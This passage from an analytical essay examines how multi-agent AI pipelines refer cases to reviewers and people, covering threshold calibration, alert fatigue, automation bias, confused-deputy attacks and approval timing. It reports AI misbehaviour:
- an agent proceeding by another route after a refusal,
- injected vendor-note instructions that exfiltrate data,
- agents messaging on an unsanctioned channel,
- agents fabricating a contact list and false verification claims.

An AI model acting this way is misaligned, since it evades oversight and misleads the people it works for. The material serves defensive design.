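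Experiments have found similar failures. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), an alert threshold flagged none of 192 ordinary replies from either of two models during calibration. After the request templates and source formats changed, it flagged 7.8% of ordinary replies from one model and 35.9% from the other. Hu and Su (2026) found in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* that a guarantee set at 90% for models answering alone held in only 74% of cases when other agents agreed on a wrong answer. Brom set a threshold for a commercial model in English, but the promised 95% accuracy held in only 8 of 51 other language settings.

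A guarantee can survive some changes. Jung and colleagues set their thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from another, and still met the target more than 90% of the time. But they changed only the answers being judged and kept the same judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that a judge's verdicts change more when it moves to a new version than they do between repeated runs of the same version.

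Referring a step can also change the cases an agent faces later, because the reviewer may choose a different action and lead the agent into a situation it would not have reached alone. *ReDAct* does not account for this, because its threshold comes from runs in which the small model never referred anything. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that separate guarantees for each step do not amount to a guarantee for the whole run.

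A guarantee may fail without warning. In tests on unfamiliar data, *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) found one visible symptom: for at least 96% of inputs, no answer reached the cut-off. That would alert an operator to a drastic change. The new analyst in the example has the opposite effect, making the risk agent more confident and sending the clerk less work.

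The usual remedy is to set the threshold again. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for hospital software, requires this whenever the acting model changes. The system first runs in shadow mode, recording its decisions without carrying them out, until it has collected at least a few hundred cases. Independent clinicians then judge a sample of these cases that includes extra ones from near the threshold. The extra cases help locate the threshold but make the sample less like ordinary traffic, so a company that wants a statistical guarantee would have to correct for them.

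Resetting the threshold from too few cases can do more harm than leaving it alone. *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* (2026), a study of transaction screening, found that thresholds based on short recent periods did worse than the old one when missed violations were very costly. The invoice company has only ten bad invoices a day to learn from. It could run a new analyst in shadow mode on the same invoices as the old one. The new analyst would take control of payments only after people had checked enough of the cases where the two lead to different decisions, along with a random sample of the rest.

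## Escalation chains: from AI reviewers to people

The pipeline uses a threshold to select invoices for review, but referring an invoice helps only if the reviewer can correct it and does so. This is the fourth premise of the argument for conditional escalation. The reviewer is often another AI agent, in which case a person sees only what that agent passes on.

### Clear, block or refer

In an escalation chain, each reviewer either ends the review by clearing or blocking the case, or refers the case to the next reviewer. Suppose 1,000 bad invoices enter a chain of three AI reviewers, each of which clears 10% of those it receives, blocks 60% and refers 30%.

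| Reviewer | Receives | Clears | Blocks | Refers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 100 | 600 | 300 |
| Second | 300 | 30 | 180 | 90 |
| Third | 90 | 9 | 54 | 27 |

The chain clears 139 bad invoices and sends 27 to the clerk. The first reviewer made 100 of the 139 mistakes, and no later reviewer could correct them because none saw those invoices. If reviewer i clears a share mᵢ of the bad invoices it receives and refers a share fᵢ, the chain clears

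m₁ + f₁m₂ + f₁f₂m₃

If the first reviewer cleared 5% of bad invoices instead of 10%, and blocked the other 5%, the chain would clear 89 bad invoices instead of 139. The same improvement in the third reviewer would prevent only four or five mistakes. The best reviewer therefore prevents the most mistakes when it goes first, but it also costs the most to run there because the first reviewer reads every invoice.

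### Tiered Agentic Oversight

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) presents a chain of this kind, called TAO, for medical cases. One agent lists the expertise a case needs, and another assigns each expert to one of three tiers. Tier 1 does quick screening with up to three agents, tier 2 does specialist review with up to two, and tier 3 has a single expert for complex or critical cases. The experts are general language models with prompts that describe their roles.

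Each agent returns a risk grade from low to critical, a confidence between 0 and 1, its reasons, and a yes-or-no answer on whether to escalate. Only the yes-or-no answer determines whether the case is escalated. The prompt tells agents to escalate if they are unsure or the risk is high, but no threshold enforces this, so an agent can grade a case "high" and still answer no.

In TAO, a tier requests escalation if any one of its agents votes for it. This makes misses less likely but false alarms more likely, so the next tier can refuse the request. Tier 2 accepted 85.0% of the cases that tier 1 sent up, and tier 3 accepted 70.1% of those from tier 2, so a case that both lower tiers tried to escalate reached tier 3 only about 60% of the time.

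These rates do not show whether the upper tiers refused the right cases. A refusal saves an expert's time when the lower tier was overcautious, but it also returns the case to the agents that escalated it. After a refusal, the published algorithm stops the chain, and a final agent writes the answer from all the opinions so far. The same happens if the tier above is empty, because TAO chooses its agents at the start and never adds any.

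Kim and colleagues compared TAO with ten other arrangements on five benchmarks. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the reported spread after each average:

| Benchmark | TAO | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| MedSafetyBench (unethical medical requests, scored 1 to 5) | 4.85 ± 0.02 | 4.81 ± 0.08 |
| Red teaming (appropriate responses) | 64.6% ± 3.8 | 60.6% ± 2.6 |
| SafetyBench (health questions) | 92.0% ± 2.1 | 91.3% ± 1.8 |
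| Medical triage (choices that fit a stated value, such as fairness) | 62.0% ± 2.2 | 57.1% ± 1.7 |
| MM-SafetyBench (attacks with images, share resisted) | 90.3% ± 1.2 | 89.2% ± 1.9 |

TAO leads every time, but its lead is larger than the two spreads combined only on triage. Its largest lead with any model was 8.2 points, on red teaming with Gemini 2.0 Flash. With OpenAI's o3 it only tied for first on SafetyBench, and with both models it came second on MedSafetyBench.

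The paper is also inconsistent about MedSafetyBench. The text describes a harmfulness score on which lower is safer, while the tables mark the highest score as the best. A harmfulness score near 5 would mean that the models complied with almost every unethical request, so the tables probably reverse the scale. If they do not, TAO was the least safe of the 11 arrangements with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Removing tiers and adding doctors

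The tier-removal tests used the same benchmark, so they also depend on whether a higher score means safer. If it does, removing any tier made TAO less safe. Removing all three tier 1 agents reduced safety the most and removing the single tier 3 agent reduced it the least, but the tests can't separate the effect of a tier's position from the effect of how many agents it has.

Putting the strongest model in tier 1 and weaker ones above it avoids that difficulty. TAO did nearly as well with this order as with the strongest model in every tier, and better than with the order reversed. This agrees with the invoice chain calculation and goes against the common practice of putting a cheap model first.

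In the clinician study, six doctors each worked through 20 triage scenarios, making their own decision before seeing TAO's path through the tiers and its recommendation. TAO was right on 8 of the 20 scenarios (40%) by itself and on 12 (60%) with the doctors' feedback, while the doctors averaged 51.8% on their own. The feedback corrected four errors and introduced no new ones. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if feedback were as likely to introduce an error as to correct one, four changes would all go the same way one time in eight.

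The doctors saw every scenario, so the study measures what their feedback adds after a referral, not whether TAO refers the right cases. They also disagreed about how well TAO had done. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability of their average rating was 0.61 for whether a case needed human oversight, 0.26 for whether TAO's answer was appropriate, and −0.10 (effectively no agreement) for whether it had dealt with the main safety risks.

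TAO's confidence tended to be higher when it requested human review than in other cases, and confidence above 0.90 mostly went with a risk grade of high or critical. The requests seem to follow assessed risk more than doubt. Kim and colleagues call the link with high confidence counter-intuitive, but an agent's confidence in TAO refers to its own risk grade, so an agent that is 95% sure a case is critical has good reason to ask for a doctor. Requests made on this basis can flag dangers the agents recognise, but not a dangerous case that they confidently grade as low.

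### Self-harm screening by repeated sampling

In *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Karnam and Joshi (2026) designed a chain that refers uncertain cases to a clinician. Three agents (Worker, Risk and Legal) in turn label a text as safe, unsafe or "escalate". The first safe or unsafe label ends the review, so the clinician receives the text only if all three agents escalate it. Each agent reads the original text, so later agents don't miss details that a summary might omit.

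An agent's label comes from many calls to the model. The software estimates how often the model gives each label and puts a margin of error around each estimate:

w = √(ln(4KT²/δ) / 2T)

where K is the number of labels (three), T is the number of calls made for that label, and δ is the accepted chance of a mistake. The software drops a label when the top of its range falls below the bottom of the leading label's range. If one label remains, the agent returns it. If the budget of calls runs out first, the agent escalates.

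If δ is 5%, even a model that gives the same answer every time needs 24 calls per label, or 72 in total, before the ranges separate. That would explain why the chain referred every text to a clinician when each agent was limited to 50 calls, and why the versions that worked used roughly 80 to 90 calls per text. Many of these calls look avoidable, because each answer is evidence about all three labels. Counting each call towards all three would reduce the total from 72 to 24.

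The main test used 161 chatbot responses about suicide and self-harm. The counts below follow from the published rates.

| Result | One call to one agent | One call per agent in the chain | Up to 100 calls per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses labelled unsafe | 15.9% (7 of 44) | 11.4% (5 of 44) | 9.5% (4 of 42) |
| 95% interval | 7.9–29.4% | 5.0–24.0% | 3.7–22.1% |
| Unsafe responses labelled safe | 28.3% | 29.0% | 28.3% |
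| Referred to a clinician | 2.5% | 1.9% | 3.7% |

The fall in false alarms from 15.9% to 9.5%, which Karnam and Joshi describe as a 40% reduction, is a difference of three responses, and the intervals overlap almost completely. The chain avoided two of those three false alarms without repeated sampling. The last column leaves out two safe responses that went to a clinician. If staff have to look at everything the system labels unsafe or refers, they would examine six safe responses instead of seven. On 250 Reddit posts, the false-alarm rate fell from 23.7% to 22.7%.

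The number of missed cases did not fall. With up to 100 calls per agent, the chain cleared 32 unsafe responses and referred only about four to a clinician. Karnam and Joshi attribute the misses partly to bad labels, since some of the responses labelled unsafe were appropriate refusals. Every version that produced labels also missed the same five of 50 posts from a suicide forum on Reddit. Two of the writers denied any suicidal intent, one was asking how to help somebody else, and two expressed distress indirectly.

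More sampling could not have caught these posts, because the guarantee is only that, with probability at least 1 − δ, an agent either returns the model's most frequent answer or escalates. That answer can be wrong. If the model calls a dangerous message safe 95 times in 100, repeated sampling will confirm the mistake, and no clinician will see the message.

The same limit applies to the claim that errors grow only with the logarithm of the number of cases, because that calculation counts an error only when the model departs from its most frequent answer. A chain that misses 28.3% of dangerous messages will miss about 283 in 1,000 and 566 in 2,000.

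### What reaches the clerk

Few cases reached a clinician in the self-harm study, but a cautious system can easily have the opposite problem. Suppose the invoice company's risk agent catches 90% of wrong invoices and flags 10% of good ones. The clerk then receives

10 × 0.90 + 990 × 0.10 = 9 + 99 = 108

cases a day, of which 9 are wrong, or one in 12. The workload depends almost entirely on the false alarms. Catching every wrong invoice would add one case a day, while halving the false-alarm rate would remove about 50.

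The company's original risk agent referred 58 invoices a day to the clerk. Eight were bad, and the clerk stopped six of them. The more cautious agent finds one more bad invoice a day but nearly doubles the clerk's queue. The company gains only if the clerk stops more than two-thirds of the nine bad invoices. If the extra load reduced the clerk's success rate from 75% to 60%, the company would stop 5.4 bad invoices a day, fewer than the original six.

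### Alert fatigue

People tend to pay less attention to warnings as they receive more of them, especially when most are false. Hospitals call this alert fatigue and have studied it for much longer than AI developers have. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a study in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug interaction warnings, depending on the health system. It also describes a medical centre where staff received 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant, the same proportion of false alarms as in the clerk's queue. The centre withdrew the system and cut the number of alerts by 75%.

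A high override rate does not prove fatigue, though. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override may be justified, and a careful doctor would override most of those 48 alerts. Stronger evidence would be that people miss more genuine warnings as the number of alerts grows. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* provides partial evidence from a survey of British nurses. Those who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance than those who received fewer than 10, but the nurses were judging themselves.

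*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment that measured how often people miss dangerous commands. In it, 1,053 paid testers answered permission prompts from a coding agent, and the experimenters replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

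Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands it allowed, so having a person review everything as well would have raised the share stopped to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default, so it had a commercial interest in them. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure the check's false-alarm rate. Anthropic's usage data suggest that users' attention depends on what they are asked as well as how often, since they approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans.

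Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough, either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately let through about 40% of those seven. Those who first set standing rules let through about 60%, even though they saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18.

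The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they wrote. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules, a participant had explicitly approved 133. The two designs differed in more than the number of prompts, so Yan does not claim to have isolated the effect of that number. But the company can't assume that a shorter queue will make the clerk more careful.

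### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation and discount evidence against it. Unlike fatigue, it can affect the first case of the day. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system did not flag.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that measured how wrong advice affects radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct grades fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The study did not use a real AI system. A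 deployed one might be wrong less often, which could lead to fewer mistakes overall but might also make each wrong suggestion more convincing.

Doctors also miss many errors in text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks close to their real work. An experienced clerk with a stake in the result may therefore do better than Anthropic's testers, although the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task.

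With conditional escalation, people don't see errors in the cases that aren't escalated. The clerk sees 108 invoices, and nobody checks the other 892, one of which is wrong on average. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, with an AI system that detects either 60% or 100% of the errors it could in principle find. When people reviewed only the flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions met their error target at the lower detection rate and 21 at the higher one. When people also carried out ordinary reviews of other cases, those numbers rose to 25 and 27.

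The flagged-only figure was also 17 when detection stayed at 80% and human reviewers corrected only 60% of the errors they were shown. A weak reviewer therefore had the same effect as a weak detector, because the share of errors corrected is the product of the two rates.

At the invoice company, ordinary review would catch few of the bad invoices that the risk agent misses. If the clerk checked 20 unflagged invoices a day at random, they would find a bad one about once every 45 working days. Over a year or two, that would still give the managers a rough idea of how many the agent misses.

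### What a reviewer needs to see

A clerk who receives only the analyst's summary is in the same position as an AI reviewer that reads nothing else. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much it matters what the reviewer is shown. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to the auditor. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are allowed, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

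Eighty volunteers, 20 for each display, judged 12 requests each, half of them unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
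| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last display stated what the action would do given the earlier steps, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and linked this to the supporting events. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from arranging that information is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The arrangement gave no advantage when the violation depended on a link across several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display. Participants also had more reason to be suspicious than the clerk, who finds one bad invoice in 12.

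For the misread contract, a good display would show the company's payment limit beside the exact amount and bank account. It would also show the contract price as €105 according to the analyst and €10.50 according to the price list, with links to page 14 and the list. If the software could not find the contract, the display should show that too, because the clerk may otherwise take a missing warning as a good sign. Hossain and colleagues likewise keep "unknown" separate from "allowed". Their monitoring software found 89.2% of violations in a separate test, so a reviewer would sometimes see an incomplete account with no sign that anything was missing.

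Poor displays already contribute to real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

The clerk also needs the reason for the referral, because an invoice that the risk agent flags as fraudulent with high confidence needs a different check from one with a blurred price. In the self-harm chain, the clinician could not tell whether an agent had asked for a specialist or had run out of calls, and Karnam and Joshi propose recording which it was.

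The order of the information may matter as much as its content. According to *Trusting the Tool*, people rely less on a wrong recommendation if they have to make their own decision before seeing it, as the doctors in the TAO study did. The clerk should therefore read the documents before the agent's opinion. Explanations reduce over-reliance when they make the answer easy to check, and can increase it otherwise, so a link to page 14, where the clerk can check the price, is better than three paragraphs on why the invoice is probably fine.

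### Refusals, delays and full queues

A referral also fails if the person who receives it never decides. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports what doctors did with 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. They overrode 59.6%, most often promising to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. They postponed another 14.6% to the next visit, and about one in ten of those more than once. Some doctors commented that the matter belonged to another physician. Each response may have been reasonable, but together they could leave a patient untreated without anyone having decided against treatment.

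The invoice company should therefore treat a refused or postponed referral as an open case. The payment stays on hold, the clerk gives a reason, and after a second postponement the invoice goes to a named colleague. If an AI reviewer refuses a referral and the agent that made it still has doubts, the case should go to someone else rather than back to that agent.

An agent can also go ahead with an action after a person has refused permission. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several permission requests, but the agent carried on by another method. The company should attach a refusal to the invoice itself, so that no agent can pay it through a different tool or in two instalments.

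If the clerk can handle 58 invoices a day and 108 arrive, the backlog grows by 50 a day. After a five-day week it stands at 250, more than four days' work, and about 230 of those belong to honest suppliers waiting for their money. Delays begin well before the queue is full. If λ cases arrive at random each day and one clerk can handle an average of μ, a standard queueing model puts the average time from arrival to decision at

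1 / (μ − λ) days

If a review desk can handle 120 escalations in an eight-hour day, the delay is 40 minutes when 108 arrive and four hours when 118 arrive. A company that staffs its desk for the average load will have long delays on ordinary busy days.

If the company pays invoices the clerk has not reached, a full queue leads to automatic approval. Telling the clerk to work faster may have much the same effect, though less visibly, since the people in the approval experiment who decided in 16 seconds approved more than half the unsafe requests. The company can legitimately refer fewer cases to fit the queue only if its managers accept that this assigns a lower cost to a wrong payment. It can first remove invoices whose expected loss is smaller than the price of a review, then sort the rest by expected loss and due date, and call in a second reviewer when a large payment is almost due.

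A sudden rise in referrals should also alert someone who can stop the pipeline, because the cause may be a fault in it rather than more bad invoices. The self-harm chain sent every text to a clinician only because its budget was set too low. Claude Code, the agent in Anthropic's experiment, has a related rule. If its check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user about each action. That brings in a person when something may be wrong, but users nearly always approve such prompts. At the invoice company, a manager could instead decide one larger question, such as whether to hold all 40 flagged invoices from one supplier until someone has phoned that supplier.

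## Authority and responsibility when a task is handed on

Suppose the clerk reads a referred invoice carefully and approves it. The payment agent still has to pay that invoice, for that amount, to that supplier. The fifth premise of the argument for conditional escalation is that the agent will do this and nothing else. Whether that premise holds depends on what the earlier agents have handed over.

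A handoff can transfer a task, permission to act, or responsibility for the result, and any of these can move without the others. Permission is what the company's and the bank's software will let an agent do. Responsibility is the duty to answer for what happens, which includes explaining it, putting it right and bearing the cost. For example, an analyst agent may be told to settle an invoice without being given permission to pay it. Another agent may still be able to make payments with last month's bank credentials, even though it no longer has a task that requires them.

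Responsibility cannot pass to an agent. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues point out that agents' identities are short-lived and that dismissal and liability do not deter them. They recommend that every agent have an identifiable party who answers for its actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails around it. When the analyst hands on an invoice, some authority may pass with the work, but the same manager answers for the payment.

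### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a component that uses its wide permissions on behalf of another component that lacks them. The analyst cannot reach the bank, but it can send messages to the payment agent. Suppose text in an invoice misleads the analyst into requesting an immediate payment to a new account. The payment agent treats the request as legitimate and pays. Neither agent has exceeded its permissions, so a review of each agent's access rights would find nothing wrong.

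Ordinary software can have the same fault. Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to it, because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever sends an instruction.

This weakens the best reason for splitting the invoice work, which was to keep the agent that reads outsiders' documents away from the bank. The separation protects the money only if the payment agent refuses requests that the analyst has no right to make. In systems where agents can start other agents, an agent may also get around the separation by launching a new one that has the permission it lacks and delegating the forbidden action to it.

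### Three entries on the OWASP list

OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, published a top ten for agentic applications in December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Three of the entries concern what passes between agents. The wording below comes from the launch post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The last column applies each entry to the invoice company.

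| Entry | OWASP's wording | A possible case at the invoice company |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and privilege abuse | "leaked credentials let them operate far beyond their intended scope" | The payment agent's bank credentials end up in notes that another agent reads |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | "Spoofed inter-agent messages misdirected entire clusters" | A forged message from "the risk agent" clears a payment |
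| Cascading failures | "False signals cascaded through automated pipelines with escalating impact" | One mistaken fraud alert freezes payments to every supplier |

*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by the list's co-lead, illustrates the first entry with a powerful credential that leaks to a less trusted agent during a handoff. An outsider's request then leads that agent to use the credential. Sotiropoulos also calls this a confused deputy, but it differs from the payment example, in which the improper request reached an agent that was meant to hold the permission. Keeping credentials out of messages prevents the leak but does not stop an improper request like the one in the payment example.

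In his example of a cascading failure, a monitoring agent mistakes harmless network traffic for an attack. The defence agents after it accept the alert and automatically shut down services that were never in danger. An error that passes from agent to agent can therefore cause harm through too much caution as well as too little.

The list is a good guide to what a company should check, but it doesn't show how often these failures happen. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe the ten risks as lived experience, but they name an incident for only six of them, and these three are not among the six.

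### Permissions, signatures and provenance

The company can replace the payment agent's standing access to the bank with a separate permission for each payment. Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing authority at every delegation, so that

authority passed on ⊆ authority the sender holds ∩ authority the task needs

where ⊆ means "is contained in" and ∩ means "the overlap of". For a €420 invoice, the permission might cover one payment of up to €420 to one supplier before Friday. If the agent's standing access allowed €250,000 a day, this reduces the most that a misleading request could cost from €250,000 to €420. But somebody has to supply the limit. If a program takes it from the summary with the misread contract price, the permission will cover €4,200, and the overpayment will fit exactly.

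Permissions also have to end. Reid and colleagues describe a case in which someone shuts down a supervising agent but the agents it started keep running. They suggest passing the shutdown signal to those agents too, and setting a time limit on every agent in case the signal fails. A long task must also be interruptible when a permission changes. If a company suspends a supplier at noon, an agent that checked its permissions at nine must not keep paying it. Reid and colleagues therefore want a new authorisation check at every privileged action, especially after a handoff, a delay or a retry, because an earlier agent's output does not prove that anyone authorised the action.

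Agents can authenticate messages with digital signatures, which let the receiver confirm who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. This would expose a message from a false risk agent, but it would not catch the misled analyst's mistaken request, which is genuine and correctly signed. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* warns against treating proof of identity as proof of permission. It separates policy, which sets the conditions for an action, from authorisation, which tests whether a request meets them, and from enforcement, which acts on the result. If a company signs every message but lets any signed request through, it authenticates senders without authorising their requests.

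Signatures also protect only the channels the company knows about. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in a July evaluation had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board.

Provenance would show that the new bank details came from the invoice and not from the company's supplier register. Reid and colleagues recount a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several developers share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look it up. That agent created an empty file with a fitting name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it was not real. A label showing that an agent had created the file without a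 source would have distinguished it from a real list.

A label helps only if something acts on it, and agents rarely check another agent's sources. Keeping the sensitive value away from the agents is safer. In a design that Reid and colleagues describe for confidential data, agents handle a placeholder, and a trusted program fills in the real value after checking that the agents are allowed to use it. The payment agent could then ask to pay "supplier 318", and ordinary code would take the account number from the register. A fraudster would have to change the register, so the staff who maintain it would be the next target.

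### "The risk agent approved it"

At 9:00 the risk agent approves a payment of €420 to a supplier's registered account. At 9:20 an employee changes the account in the register because of a convincing email. At 9:30 the payment agent sends €420 to the new account and records that the risk agent approved the payment. That record is wrong, because the risk agent approved a payment to the old account and never checked the new one.

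Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the usual form, in which an agent checks something, such as a file or web page, and then acts on its old copy after the original has changed. The survey also cites a study that found the problem in ten open-source browser agents, because a page can change between the agent's plan and its click. The Decentralized Identity Foundation notes that authority, too, may be valid when issued but no longer exist when an agent acts. For example, the manager who approved the payment may have changed jobs by then.

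One remedy, described in lecture slides from UT Austin, is to tie each approval to one exact action. The software computes a digest of the proposed action, a short code that changes if any detail of the action changes. It stores the digest with the approver's identity, the time, an expiry time 15 minutes later and a single-use number. Just before acting, it computes the digest again and rejects the action if the two digests differ, the approval has expired or the number has already been used. At 9:30 the new account would produce a different digest, so the software would reject the payment.

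The digest protects only the details that go into it. If the designer includes the supplier's name and the amount but leaves out the account number, the 9:20 change goes through. The digest also cannot detect outside changes that leave the action the same, such as the company suspending the supplier at 9:25, so the software has to look up those facts again. If the clerk approves a wrong payment of €4,200 because the display shows a contract price of €105, the digest will still match.

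A short expiry time on approvals leaves less time for bank details to change before payment. Suppose a supplier changes its details once every five years, or about 1,250 working days. If the company waits four working days between approval and payment, the details will have changed for 4 in every 1,250 invoices, or about three of the day's 1,000. With a 15-minute limit in an eight-hour day, that falls to one invoice every 40 working days. The company can't pay everything within 15 minutes of approval, since it schedules many payments for their due dates. But it could approve each invoice early, compare the details again on the due date, and send the clerk only the three or so that have changed. Most of those changes will be legitimate, but a change made to steal a payment would look the same.

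*Mind the Gap* (2025), an early study of this problem in agents, describes a countermeasure in which a language model rewrites the user's request so that the agent either acts in a single safe step or confirms the current state right before acting. This is easy to add, but it relies on the agent following the new wording. The payment software can compare digests whether or not the agent follows its instructions, and the results of the earlier experiment with failing protective services supported that kind of block.

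The word "approved" can also mislead even when nothing has changed. The risk agent's score is an opinion about the invoice, and the managers' rule turns a low score into permission. If the analyst writes "risk agent approved" in a free-text note, a later agent may mistake the opinion for permission. In an example from Sotiropoulos, an assistant tells a finance employee that it has verified the policy requirements for a supplier payment. The claim is based on a corrupted entry in the assistant's memory, and the employee approves a fraudulent payment. The assistant's claim should point to the check that was run and its inputs, so that the employee can see whether the requirements were verified.

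### Tracing a failure to an agent

After a wrong payment, managers will want to know which agent caused it. Reid and colleagues distinguish three reasons why managers may not find out. The logs may be incomplete. Even in complete logs, the decisive step may be hard to recognise. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from several actions that were each reasonable.

Invoice processing can fail in this last way. The analyst reports €105 and adds that the scan is blurred. A second agent, instructed to remove minor details when it shortens summaries, cuts the remark. The risk agent sees matching prices and gives a low score, and the payment agent pays. The company would have kept its money if the analyst had asked for a better scan, if the second agent had kept the remark, or if the risk agent had opened the contract.

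*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can find the cause from the logs. It uses failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which people had marked the responsible agent and the decisive step:

decisive step = the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success

The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the step. The invoice company makes about 20 wrong payments in a five-day week. At those rates, a model would identify the right agent for about 11 of them and the right step for about three.

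A later method, *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025), has the model infer the hidden cause of an error, propose a correction and predict whether the run would then have succeeded. On the same collection, it identified the right step in 47.5% of failures from automatically built systems, compared with 16.7% for the baseline. For hand-built systems, which are more complex, it identified 29.3%, compared with 12.1%. The hand-built part has only 58 cases, so 29.3% is 17 correct answers, with a 95% interval from about 19% to 42%.

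Part of the difficulty comes from asking for a single cause. The definition picks the earliest correctable step even when a later correction would have worked equally well, so the analyst would always be held responsible for the blurred scan. The studies of failed runs described earlier also cast doubt on there being a single cause, since annotators often disagreed about which step was to blame and many runs had a second, independent fault.

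Because the invoice company's agents run in a fixed order, it can go beyond reading logs and repeat a case with one message changed. If the risk agent flags the invoice in 19 of 20 repeats when it receives the right price, but in only one of 20 when it receives the wrong one, the analyst's misreading caused the risk agent to miss the problem. The company can test the blurred-scan remark in the same way. If both changes prevent the payment, it has two faults to repair and doesn't need to blame only one. These tests require the exact messages, so Reid and colleagues recommend logging every action, handoff and intermediate output. They also recommend giving each running agent a separate identity, because two copies of the same analyst would otherwise be indistinguishable in the log.

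The managers can know which agent acted without knowing who is responsible for it. Reid and colleagues list three ways this can happen: several agents or people share one account, an agent serves several people without recording whose task it is doing, or the company never connected the agent's identity to an owner. They think existing standards can fix these gaps. They also suggest assigning accountability in advance to a role, such as the owner of the payment process. The company can then say on the first day who must compensate a supplier, even if finding the faulty handoff takes a month.

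### When the agents belong to different organisations

All of this assumes that the company controls every agent. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers according to the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. The last column shows how the tiers apply to the invoice company.

| Tier | Who governs the agents | Basis for trust | What the company can do about a suspect agent |
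|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | Known origin of every agent | Read its logs, withdraw its permissions, stop it |
| Federated governance | Several organisations under agreed rules | A shared framework or mediating party | Stop its own agents and use the framework's procedures for the other |
| Open environments | No central authority | Verification, or none | Contain its own agents and refuse to deal with the other |

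The company starts in the first tier. If it joins a purchasing platform where suppliers' agents submit invoices and negotiate corrections, it moves to the second tier. It can still limit what its own payment agent does, but it can't narrow the permissions of a supplier's agent or rerun that agent's decision with a different message. It depends on the platform's rules for identity and shared records. If its agents deal with unknown sellers on the open internet, it loses those rules too, unless the participants voluntarily adopt common standards.

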